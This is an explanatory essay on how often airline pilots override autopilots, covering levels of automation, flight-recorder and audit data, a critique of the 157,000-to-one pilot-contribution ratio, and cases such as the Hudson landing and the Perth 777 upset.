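# Human override of automated systems: what aviation autopilots show about how often people must intervene and how intervention is designed

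## What does an autopilot do, and what counts as overriding it?

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold a path or target the pilots have selected. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it as automatic control of pitch (nose up or down), roll (wings banked left or right) and, in some aircraft, yaw (nose swinging from side to side). The simplest autopilots do very little. In Smithsonian magazine's *Let George Fly the Plane*, an airline pilot recalls a 1969 light aircraft whose autopilot could hold a compass heading but not an altitude.

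An airliner's autopilot works alongside several other systems. The flight management computer stores the route and calculates how to fly it. Autothrust (autothrottle on some types) adjusts engine power. The flight director shows steering commands on the pilots' main display, and crews either follow them by hand or use them to check the autopilot (Federal Register, 1997). The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), produced by a working group of two US aviation safety committees, credits this equipment with a significant part in the industry's safety record.

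To override automation is to reject its action or recommendation in favour of one's own. Overrides are often hard to recognise on an ordinary flight, because pilots change what the automation is doing all the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to any error it has made.

### One short flight

On a flight of about an hour between two cities, two pilots sit at the controls. The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft's path, while the "pilot monitoring" watches the aircraft's state, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. Before departure, they load the flight plan into the flight management computer. If they enter the wrong route, the autopilot will follow it accurately.

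The pilot flying takes off by hand. The airline in the Smithsonian magazine account allows pilots to engage the autopilot from 200 feet, but the writer doubts he has ever seen anyone do it that low. He says most pilots hand-fly until much higher, often above 18,000 feet. When to engage it is partly a matter of preference. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline, and 85.3 percent reported hand-flying as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Only 17 said they switched the automation on as soon as they could after takeoff.

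In lateral navigation mode (LNAV), the autopilot steers the aircraft along the stored route. Vertical navigation mode (VNAV) does the same for climbs and descents, but the aircraft will not leave its present altitude until a pilot dials a new one into the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons on the instrument panel. In some modes the autothrust holds the speed by adjusting engine power, and in others the autopilot holds it by raising or lowering the nose. Pilots therefore have to know which mode is active, and a small display called the flight mode annunciator shows this.

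During cruise, a controller clears the flight direct to a point further along, and the pilots change the stored route. To avoid a storm ahead, they switch from LNAV to heading mode and turn a knob to steer around it. To descend, they select a lower altitude. The autopilot steers the aircraft throughout, using only targets that people have given it.

On the approach, the pilots extend the flaps and landing gear and make sure the aircraft slows to the right speeds. Most then turn the autopilot off and land by hand. The pilot who wrote the magazine account usually turns it off somewhere below 5,000 feet. Many airliners can land automatically, but he had needed that ability only once, in fog at Los Angeles. Dispatchers requested his other automatic landings because they had to keep the aircraft certified for such landings, and he stayed ready to take over each time.

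*Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA's guidance to airlines, says the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane", with the automation on or off. This is clear as a statement of responsibility, but the autopilot moves the controls for most of the cruise. Arguments about whether pilots "really fly the plane" tend to confuse being responsible for the airplane with moving its controls.

### Which human actions are overrides?

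The flight contains four kinds of human action, and only one of them is an override.

The first is planned manual flight, such as takeoff or a landing by hand, in which the pilot has no complaint about the autopilot. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a more stressful example. A crew has set up an automatic landing on Runway 01 when the controller reports strong south winds and sends them to Runway 19, which has no equipment for automatic landings and lies beyond mountains. The pilots have to disengage the autopilot and fly the approach themselves, under time pressure. This is a takeover, because control passes from the automation to a person, but the crew did not reject anything the autopilot did. It had been working correctly, and they took over because the job had changed to one it could not do.

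Pilots also give the automation new targets, as with the direct clearance and the turn around the storm. These actions are interventions in the broad sense, since they change what the system is doing or was about to do. But they are not overrides, because the system is meant to take new targets from the pilot, just as a lift is meant to take a new floor from a passenger.

Pilots can also override automation by rejecting what it is doing. In one example from the FAA guidance, a pilot edits the route and expects a level right turn at constant speed, but the aircraft begins rolling left, adding power and pitching up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrust and returns to the intended path by hand. In another example, VNAV is not holding the intended path, so the pilot changes to vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The autopilot stays on,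 but this is still an override because the pilot has rejected what the automation was doing and substituted a different method.

Finally, pilots monitor without acting. In one example from the guidance, an aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path and loses speed, which would normally call for a correction. Then the wind-shear warning sounds (wind shear is a sudden change of wind over a short distance), and the automation switches to escape commands. The pilot decides not to interfere. That may be the most important decision of the flight, but a count of control inputs would not include it.

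Some cases are hard to classify. A pilot who sees the speed building in an automated descent and extends the speedbrakes, panels that add drag, is intervening to help the automation hold its path. Sometimes one pilot overrides the other. In the guidance, a monitoring pilot who gets no response to two successive challenges announces "I have control" and takes over. Whether that also counts as overriding automation depends on whether the autopilot was flying.

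Counting all these actions together gives a meaningless total. Suppose that on one flight the pilots select nine new targets, switch out of VNAV once because it is not holding the path, and disconnect the autopilot to land. Counting every intervention gives eleven, which would suggest that aircraft cannot get through an hour without human help. Counting only autopilot disconnections gives one, which might suggest that pilots hardly do anything until the runway is in sight. Counting overrides also gives one, the switch out of VNAV, and only this count measures how often the automation was wrong and a person corrected it.

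An override rate is the share of automated actions or recommendations that people reject. This works for a warning system, which issues countable advice, but an autopilot makes small corrections continuously, so analysts have to count overrides per flight or per hour instead. The same behavior can produce two very different rates, both correct, depending on the denominator. A pilot who receives two collision warnings in a year and rejects one has an override rate of 50 percent per warning and a tiny one per flight.

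### Systems that recommend, systems that ask, systems that act

What a person must do to override a system depends on what the system does if the person does nothing. Engineers have long described this with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978. The table below follows the version Inagaki reproduces, with an added last column showing what each level leaves for the person to do.

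| Level | What the computer does | What the person must do to get a different result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing to reject |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose, or look beyond the list |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decline to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Withhold approval |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | Veto in time |
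| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Notice the report and undo or stop the action |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Ask, then undo or stop the action |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | Find out some other way |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No override available |

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. From level 6 up, the action goes ahead even if the person is distracted or undecided, whereas at level 5 and below it does not.

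A single number is too crude to describe how automated a machine is. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. They argued that the choice of what to automate, and how far, matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

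The cockpit has examples of each. Acquiring information includes filtering it. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, some aircraft hold back the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after the takeoff decision speed, so that it does not distract the crew at a critical moment. Analysis includes a terrain display that combines position, altitude and a map database and colours the ground red, amber or green by its height relative to the aircraft. Inagaki's example of decision selection is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects an approaching aircraft and tells the crew, for instance, to climb. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are certain that it is wrong. In the form he describes, TCAS cannot move the controls, so he places it at level 4. The autopilot itself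 is an example of implementation.

This helps explain why Inagaki and Bhana appear to disagree. Inagaki says that aviation does not automate action to a high level. Bhana puts the automation that pilots use at level 7 in the table, where the system acts and then necessarily informs them. Inagaki was referring to collision and terrain warnings, which leave the manoeuvre to the pilot, while Bhana was writing about flight management systems, which compute a solution and fly it. Both descriptions can be true in the same cockpit at the same time. In its guidance, the FAA advises airlines against rigid levels in their procedures because crews switch the autopilot, autothrust and flight director on and off independently, and the combinations cannot be ranked from least to most automated.

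A low level of action automation is not always the cautious choice either. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a terrain warning that left the response entirely to the pilots. They responded immediately but did not retract the speedbrakes they had extended earlier for the descent. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the speedbrakes automatically at full thrust could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and extended speedbrakes at once.

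Two phrases from wider debates about automation describe levels on this scale. A human is *in the loop* when the system needs that person's choice or approval to complete an action, as at levels 2 to 5. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can stop it, as at level 6 and, if the action is slow or reversible enough, level 7. On the short flight, the pilots are in the loop for a change of altitude, because they must select it, and on the loop while the autopilot flies the climb.

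Pilots use "in the loop" differently, to mean aware of what the aircraft is doing, as in the FAA guidance to stay "in the loop by mentally flying the aircraft". A pilot who loses that awareness is out of the loop, even if the system's design puts them on the loop with every control in reach.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Anyone who supervises automation can make two kinds of mistake, which are following it when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right. Suppose a car's satnav gives a driver 1,000 instructions, and 20 are wrong because a road is closed or a turn no longer exists. The base rate of error is 2 percent, which is the chance that any given instruction is wrong, before the driver considers any evidence about that turn.

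The driver knows the area fairly well. She spots 16 of the 20 bad instructions and follows the other four. Those four are misses, cases in which the automation was wrong and the person did not step in. She also doubts 5 percent of the 980 good instructions, which makes 49 false alarms. If she acts on them, she takes 49 needless detours. She doubts 65 instructions in all, and is right to doubt about one in four of them.

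If she gets a better satnav, wrong only 20 times in 10,000, and her judgement stays the same, she catches 16 of the 20 errors. But she also wrongly doubts 5 percent of the 9,980 good instructions, which makes 499 false alarms, so only about one doubt in 32 is justified. Her doubts are now nearly always mistaken because the satnav has improved, even though she is no worse a driver.

Warning systems also produce false alarms. TCAS can issue unnecessary advice, though Inagaki says this is infrequent. A pilot who rejects such advice is correcting the machine's error, so an action can count as an override whether the pilot or the machine was right.

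### The argument for keeping a person in charge

The usual argument for human authority over automation is that people rarely need to step in, but those rare cases carry much of the risk, so a person must keep the power to override.

The FAA calls monitoring and cross-checking a possible last line of defence against aviation accidents. A National Academies Press volume describes supervising automated systems as light and boring in routine periods and extremely demanding when action is critical, with each event coming from a huge set of possibilities, most of which will never occur in the system's operating life. If designers cannot list the emergencies in advance, it seems prudent to keep someone aboard who can improvise.

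The argument depends on factual claims, though, and evidence can count against each of them. One claim is about how often people override automation and how often they needed to. Landing by hand or selecting a new altitude does not count as an override.

Rare events can account for much of the risk even if human intervention does nothing to reduce it. The value of overrides is the harm they prevent minus the harm they cause when the automation was right.

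The last is ability. A disconnect button gives a pilot the authority to take control, but to use that authority well, the pilot has to notice the fault, judge it correctly and fly the aircraft in whatever condition the automation leaves it. The pilot may have to do this within seconds and after a long stretch of watching the automation work.

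## How often do airline pilots intervene?

Flight recorders store whether the autopilot is on, so their data can partly answer this question. In *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, a blog post from Cranfield University in England, Barry (2018) analysed a year of recorder data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, about 14,000 flights. The post does not name the airline. Most of the flights were short, and the average time in the air was just under 72 minutes.

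Barry added up the time each flight spent in the air with the autopilot off. Nearly 80 percent of flights had "just four minutes" of manual flight, presumably meaning four minutes or less, which is about 6 percent of the average flight. On 95 percent of flights the total was under 7 minutes 20 seconds, or about 10 percent of the average flight. These totals cover the climb after takeoff as well as the approach and landing.

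On long flights the shares would be much smaller, because the extra time is cruise, which the autopilot flies. Four minutes of an eight-hour flight is 0.8 percent. Suppose two crews each fly 800 hours a year, one on 72-minute flights and the other on eight-hour flights, with four minutes of manual flight each time. The first crew makes about 667 flights and steers by hand for 44 hours, while the second makes 100 flights and steers by hand for less than seven hours. Each crew's two pilots share that time. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and used short-haul or long-haul flying as one marker of how much practice a pilot gets.

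Airlines also differ in how much they want their pilots to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that two of the nine US carriers its auditors visited discouraged manual flight in normal conditions. One told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments, where its own senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew. Monitoring can also discourage manual flight. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they do not want to trigger alerts in the airline's flight data programme. Barry's sample comes from a single fleet, so it cannot show how wide these differences are.

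### Three minutes, six minutes, seven minutes

Several other figures circulate in the press, usually in articles about whether airliners need pilots at all.

The lowest figure for how long pilots steer by hand is three minutes per flight. It comes from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, whom CNN quoted in 2015. Ask the Pilot's *Pilotless Planes?* (2015), an angry rebuttal by the airline pilot Patrick Smith, brought it to a wider audience. Smith says the true figure is higher but does not give one.

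Boeing pilots spend "just seven minutes" piloting on a typical flight, and Airbus pilots spend less, according to a New York Times figure that Smith quotes in Ask the Pilot's *We are told that planes basically fly themselves. How true is this?* The version usually repeated specifies the Boeing 777 and gives Airbus pilots half as long. That version is based on a survey, so it reflects how long pilots believe they spend. *Despite Consumer Worries, the Future of Aviation Will Be More Automated* (Rice and Winter, 2019) gives an average of three to six minutes for larger aircraft.

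All of these figures are roughly right as estimates of time spent steering by hand. The range of three to six minutes fits Barry's recorder data well, and seven minutes would be near the top of his distribution. The claimed gap between Boeing and Airbus is less well supported, because Barry's aircraft were all Airbuses and a 777 flies longer routes with different crews.

Pilots' own accounts of how much they hand-fly call for some caution. The Inspector General's auditors cite a 2010 study in which 80 percent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet. An airliner climbing at 2,500 feet a minute takes four minutes to reach that height, which is as much manual flying as most of Barry's flights had in total, including the approach and landing. A pilot in Smithsonian magazine said that most of his colleagues hand-fly until much higher, often above 18,000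 feet. At the same rate of climb, that takes over seven minutes, and adding a hand-flown landing would put the flight in the top 5 percent of the A319 fleet for manual flying time. These airlines may have had different habits, but pilots can also easily remember the flights they enjoyed flying and forget the others.

### Why minutes of manual flight do not count interventions

Smith objects to the three-minute figure mainly because he thinks it measures the wrong thing. His example is a Boeing 767 descending from 25,000 to 7,000 feet with the autopilot on throughout.

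One pilot dials 7,000 feet into the altitude window, and the other checks it. The first pilot then starts the descent through the flight management computer, usually after setting the speeds he wants. At around 11,000 feet he has to slow down, because the limit below 10,000 feet is 250 knots. The vertical navigation mode (VNAV) can do this by itself, but it sometimes takes the aircraft off its profile and creates more work. So he switches to vertical speed mode, reduces the rate of descent to 1,000 feet a minute or less, and sets 250 knots. He keeps adjusting the rate until the speed is right, perhaps raising the speedbrakes. At 10,000 feet he changes mode again. The descent takes at least eight inputs, not counting those for turns, and no manual flying.

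Most of those inputs only give the automation new targets. Leaving VNAV is harder to classify, but it meets the definition of an override. Smith expects the automation to handle the next two minutes badly, so he substitutes his own method before anything has gone wrong. If he does this on most descents, his override rate is close to one per flight, but a recorder set to count autopilot disconnections would not count any of these overrides.

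A reader who identified himself as a pilot commented under the article that entering the height and speed limits in the flight management computer would have made these steps unnecessary. Smith answered that no flight plays out like a controlled experiment. A count of overrides could not settle their disagreement, because one pilot may switch out of VNAV to make a correction and another out of habit.

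Smith also describes a night flight to Europe on which controllers changed the route and altitude just before the aircraft entered oceanic airspace, while the pilots also had to steer around storms. The pilots were almost constantly busy for 35 minutes, even though the autopilot was on the entire time.

The four-minute figure also overstates how much pilots intervene, since most of that time is planned takeoffs and landings. Barry says that the flights with the most manual flying include training flights, flights on which the autopilot was off for technical reasons, and others where the pilots may have decided to practise. The top 5 percent comes to about 700 flights, and he does not say how many of them belong to each group. Those 700 also would not include every flight on which the pilots were forced to take over. If an autopilot drops out in the cruise and the crew re-engages it after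 30 seconds, the flight's total manual flying time barely changes.

How much pilots hand-fly is therefore largely a matter of rules and preference. Barry opens with an American military crew who crossed the Atlantic some 70 years earlier in a Douglas C-54, a much less reliable aircraft than an A319. Their captain pressed a switch on the runway in Newfoundland, and nobody touched the controls again until the aircraft had landed in England.

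### What observers in the cockpit recorded

Someone has to observe pilots to find out why they intervene. The 2013 report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group is important here because the group had access to such observations.

In 1996 an FAA team reported that airline crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. The Performance-based operations Aviation Rulemaking Committee (PARC) and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) later set up a joint group to update that study. The group's members came from the FAA, Airbus, Boeing, airlines, the pilots' union and universities.

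The group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", which a formal board had investigated but which did not meet the definition of an accident. It also read 734 reports that pilots and air traffic staff had filed with a US reporting system between 2001 and 2007, and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. These sources cannot give a rate of intervention, because investigations start from something that went wrong and people choose whether to file a report. The group says that the frequency of reports does not represent the frequency of events.

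The exception was the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit of normal flights. The observers count defined types of event, rate the crew's performance, and write a narrative where a rating needs explaining. The LOSA Collaborative gave the working group combined results from 9,155 flights worldwide. It also supplied more than 2,200 narratives, all from flights on which the observer had rated the crew's use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding. The narratives help explain how crews adapt or go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens because they exclude ordinary flights.

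LOSA matters because successful interventions usually leave no record. If a pilot notices that the wrong altitude is set and corrects it two seconds later, nobody investigates or, probably, files a report. The working group noted that very few data sources capture pilots overcoming a bad situation. Its first finding is that pilots reduce safety and operational risks "on a frequent basis" and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. That may well be true, but the finding doesn't give a rate.

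According to the report's often-quoted figures, aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of normal flights, in over 50 percent of the major incidents reviewed and in 15 percent of the accidents.

The first figure, 20 percent, measures how often pilots had something extra to manage. Autopilot faults can make up only part of it, so it is not the share of flights on which pilots had to step in because the automation failed. The group defines a malfunction as equipment that "fails to work or works improperly", which covers the whole aircraft, and most of an airliner's equipment has nothing to do with the autopilot. A faulty fuel pump or cabin pressure controller is a malfunction, and the crew might deal with it by reading a checklist while the autopilot keeps flying. The group defines a "threat" as anything that can make the flight more complex and potentially reduce safety margins.

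The malfunction figure also omits cases in which automation needs overriding although nothing has broken. For example, an autopilot may accurately follow a wrongly entered route, or hold a speed in a mode the crew did not mean to select. LOSA observers would record those as crew errors. The number of flights on which someone should have overridden the automation might therefore be lower or higher than the malfunction figure.

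Malfunctions appear in over half of the incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents, which is not enough to show that pilots are good at stopping malfunctions from becoming accidents. The samples are small, since 15 percent of 26 accidents is about four, and over half of 20 incidents could be as few as eleven. The group also chose these events because they involved the systems that manage an aircraft's path, and it warns that its statistics do not show frequencies across all accidents and incidents. The way incidents are selected for investigation could also explain the difference. A serious malfunction is a good reason to open a formal investigation even when the aircraft lands undamaged, which would fill the incident sample with malfunctions however well the pilots performed.

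### What the regulator knew

After an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, members of Congress asked the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General to examine how the FAA oversaw pilots' use of automation. The auditors picked nine airlines at random from 81 and conducted the audit from March 2014 to November 2015. They concluded that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine how often airline pilots fly manually.

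Only two of the nine airlines had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time, but told the auditors that the estimate was not based on any industry-wide analysis. It looks low compared with Barry's data, at least if it refers to the autopilot. It would mean that pilots steer by hand for 48 minutes of an eight-hour flight, and hardly any do so for that long. Even on the short A319 flights, most crews had the autopilot on for around 94 percent of the time or more.

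In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to promote more manual flying, both in service and in training, but the auditors found that the agency had not determined whether manual flying increased. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Because the rule counts takeoffs and landings rather than minutes, a pilot who flies manually for four minutes per flight could meet it with twelve minutes of manual flying in three months.

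The auditors asked the FAA for measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots' monitoring. The FAA accepted this recommendation only in part, because it did not want metrics to be the basis for training. The auditors also asked for standards to judge whether pilots get enough training opportunities to keep and demonstrate their manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a rule it had already issued in 2013. The auditors classed both recommendations as unresolved when they published. They did not recommend counting manual flight across the industry.

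Since 2019, the 2013 rule has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly arrivals and departures manually. In November 2022 the FAA issued its *Flightpath Management* guidance, which covers manual flight and monitoring. These changes probably give pilots more practice, but the guidance is only advisory and doesn't measure how much manual flying takes place. In September 2026, Gan and Gan still cited the 2016 audit to show how little the regulator knew.

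### Rates by denominator

The most useful missing number is the rate of uncommanded autopilot disconnection, in which the autopilot switches itself off, usually because it has detected a fault or lost data it needs. This rate would give a minimum for how often automation forces a pilot to take over. Barry's totals include these events but do not separate them from cases where a pilot pressed the disconnect button. Even a good count would leave out the faults that matter most for override, in which the autopilot stays on and does the wrong thing.

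Rare faults are also hard to count by observing flights. If pilots had to override an autopilot once in every 10,000 flights, LOSA's 9,155 flights would be expected to contain about one case, with a 40 percent chance of containing none. If observers saw none, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of flights) would rule out only rates above about one in 3,000, at 95 percent confidence. Recorders can cover far more flights. Cranfield has data from hundreds of thousands, and 300,000 flights would contain about 30 cases at the same assumed rate. But a recorder shows only that the pilot changed mode, not why. To measure overrides, researchers would have to find possible cases in the recorder data and then ask the crews what happened. To measure misses, they would also need a way to identify faults that no one in the cockpit noticed.

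The table sets out what the evidence above supplies. "Unknown" marks a rate that none of it provides.

| Denominator | Manual flight | Occasions for stepping in | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per minute in the air | About 6 percent of an average flight, or less, on nearly 80 percent of A319 flights (Barry) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Per flight | Four minutes or less on nearly 80 percent of flights; under 7 minutes 20 seconds on 95 percent (Barry) | A malfunction somewhere in the aircraft on 20 percent of normal flights (PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group) | Unknown |
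| Per malfunction | Share that forces the crew to fly by hand: unknown | Share that is an autopilot fault: unknown | Unknown |
| Per autopilot fault | Share in which the autopilot switches itself off: unknown | Every such fault is a possible occasion | Share that pilots catch, and share they miss: unknown |

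## Do rare interventions matter for safety?

Nobody knows how often pilots override automation, so nobody can calculate the value of overrides by multiplying their number by the harm each one prevents. NASA researchers have tried to estimate pilots' contribution another way. In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, they report that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time a human error contributed to an accident.

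The calculation comes from *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), in which the NASA psychologist Holbrook called it a thought experiment. He started with Boeing's worldwide figures for jets from 2007 to 2016, which show 244 million departures and 388 accidents. He used an estimate that human error plays a part in up to 80 percent of accidents, or 310 of them. He also assumed that pilots intervene to manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, or about 48.8 million. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives roughly 157,000 flights with such an intervention for every accident involving human error.

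| Did Holbrook attribute the outcome to human intervention? | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| No | 195,199,690 | 78 |

### What is wrong with 157,000 to one

In the top row, 310 is the number of accidents, while 48.8 million is the number of flights on which some part of the aircraft malfunctioned, often in a minor way. The 20 percent figure comes from cockpit observers, who did not judge whether the aircraft would have crashed without a crew.

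A fair comparison requires knowing what share of those 48.8 million flights would have ended in an accident if nobody had stepped in. If it was one in 10,000, crews prevented about 4,880 accidents, nearly 16 for each one in which human error played a part. If it was one in a million, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310 involving human error. Holbrook's ratio is therefore more useful as a threshold than as a score. Crews prevented more accidents than human error contributed to only if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have led to an accident without them.

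The table is poor evidence of how human intervention affects safety, because flights with malfunctions are more dangerous to begin with and Holbrook filled the two columns using different definitions of intervention. These faults undermine the favorable ratio. They also make it wrong to conclude that human intervention makes an accident 16 times more likely, even though flights in the "yes" row had 6.4 accidents per million and flights in the "no" row had 0.4.

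The percentages also come from different samples. The 80 percent is the top of a range that two researchers published in 2001 for civil and military aviation, years before the first of Boeing's 244 million flights. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, cite a figure of over 60 percent for fatal accidents to large transport aircraft in which the flight crew was a causal factor. Using 60 percent would raise the ratio to about 210,000 to one. Holbrook's choice of 80 percent weakened his own argument, so he doesn't seem to have chosen it to get a big number.

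### What the ratio does show

Holbrook mainly objected to judging people only by their failures. Researchers draw most of what they know about human performance in aviation from accidents and other rare failures, but Boeing's data included only one accident for every 629,000 flights. He quotes a 2016 plan for air taxis in which Uber said that the quickest path to full autonomy was also the path to the safest operation. The 80 percent figure can't support that claim. Surgeons are present at almost every death on an operating table, but we can't infer from this how many patients would have died without surgery.

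Aviation lacks data about the flights that went well. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this with a problem from the Second World War, when analysts plotted the bullet holes on returning bombers and wanted to armour the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, warn designers that equipment meant to protect an aircraft from its pilots' mistakes can also remove the pilots' ability to step in.

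Researchers can look for averted events directly. Holbrook's team took recorder data from 1,000 flights, half of which had exceeded a speed limit at 1,000 feet. An algorithm found patterns that tended to come before the excess speed. The team then searched the other 500 flights for the same patterns and found examples where a pilot had reset the selected speed or slowed the descent in time. These examples are much better evidence of successful intervention than the fact that a malfunction occurred. But flying too fast at 1,000 feet is far less serious than crashing, and the method would have to work on far rarer events to show how many accidents crews prevent.

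### Accidents prevented minus accidents caused

A sounder measure is the number of accidents that people prevent minus the number they cause. Suppose airlines make 10 million flights in aircraft that can complete a normal flight without anyone aboard touching the controls. If left alone, one flight in 100,000 would crash, or 100 in all. Crews save 90 percent of these, so ten still crash. Crews also crash one in 10 million flights that would have landed safely, which adds one. The total falls from 100 to 11, so crews prevent a net 89 accidents.

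Suppose *b* is the share of flights that would crash if left alone, *s* is the share of those that crews save, and *c* is the chance that a crew crashes an otherwise safe flight. The net benefit per flight is then very nearly *b* × *s* − *c*, so crews make flying safer as long as *b* × *s* is larger than *c*. The table changes one assumption at a time, with all figures per 10 million flights.

| Assumption | Crashes if left alone | Crews prevent | Crews cause | Crashes with crews |
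|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 90 | 1 | 11 |
| Crews save only 1 percent | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Crews crash one sound flight in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Only one flight in 100 million would crash if left alone | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1.01 |

In this example, crews are worth having as long as they save more than 1 percent of the flights that need rescuing. The crews in the last row are as skilled as those in the first, but their aircraft need rescuing so rarely that the crews' own mistakes cause nearly all the crashes. At that skill level, crews stop being worth having once fewer than about one flight in nine million needs rescuing. A strong case for human control today could therefore become weak even if pilots stay just as skilled.

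As a rough estimate from Boeing's figures, if people caused all 310 of Holbrook's human-error accidents, crews would have to save one flight in about 787,000 to prevent as many accidents as they caused. The required rate is probably lower, because some of these accidents may be failed rescues rather than sound flights that crews crashed. For example, an accident in which a crew mishandles an engine fire involves human error, but the aircraft was already in trouble.

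Nobody can measure *b* for today's airliners, because they need pilots for every takeoff. The comparison only makes sense against an aircraft built to fly without pilots, and that aircraft's failure rate would depend on how well its designers had replaced the pilots.

### Three rescues and one that was not

Famous rescues can't supply the missing rate, but they do help to show what kinds of thing crews contribute.

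On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took control from the first officer, decided he could not safely reach a runway, and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The crew chose a landing place that was not on any route in the flight management computer and got the aircraft there. The automation had done nothing wrong and had given them no recommendation to reject.

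The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had much more time. On 4 November 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart minutes after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The crew held near the airport while they worked through a long series of computer-generated messages and procedures, mostly with the autopilot flying. The cockpit had five pilots that day because two were there to carry out checks. They overrode one message's recommendation to transfer fuel because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. But most of their work was diagnosis, and the autopilot made it easier by relieving them of steering. They landed safely back at Singapore.

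The Malaysia Airlines case is the clearest override of the three. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) covers a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. As the aircraft passed 38,000 feet, the crew saw a low-airspeed advisory, while another display showed the aircraft slipping fully to one side. The nose then rose steeply and the 777 climbed above 41,000 feet, losing speed. FlightGlobal reported that false acceleration values from a unit supplying motion data made the aircraft pitch. The crew disconnected the autopilot and stabilised the aircraft, according to an FAA directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*.

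Disconnecting the autopilot may not have been enough. According to a post in the pilots' forum thread *Malaysia Airlines 777 Perth?*, the autothrottle then commanded more thrust, and the captain had to pull the levers back to idle by hand. The flight returned to Perth. The crew corrected a danger that the aircraft's own equipment had created. Their intervention was safer than leaving the faulty 777 alone, but a 777 without the fault would not have needed it.

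An incident in October 2025 belongs in a different category from those in which a crew rescued an aircraft after a computer fault, although it looks similar. A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without warning at 35,000 feet. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries.

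The crew do not appear to have stopped the pitch-down. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators based on preliminary US data, says that the movement lasted four to five seconds "before autopilot corrected". A directive on the fault from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also says that the autopilot stayed engaged throughout. Investigators suspect a fault in one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, which control pitch and roll. The crew then began a precautionary descent and diverted to Tampa, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

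That was a sensible decision. The crew could not know whether the fault would return, and EASA warned that in the worst case the fault could overload the aircraft's structure. But one part of the automation failed, another part recovered, and only then did the pilots change the plan. Holbrook's method would count this as a malfunction that pilots managed, the same as the 777 incident over the Indian Ocean.

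### The case against relying on pilots

Automation has probably prevented many accidents. The PARC/CAST working group gave it a significant part of the credit for the industry's safety record, and EASA says that new technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supported pilots better. Automation's share of the fall in accident rates is hard to estimate because engines, weather radar, air traffic control and training improved over the same decades. Still, when automation prevents an accident by itself, the crew no longer has to prevent it, which lowers *b* in the formula above and with it the value of having someone ready to step in.

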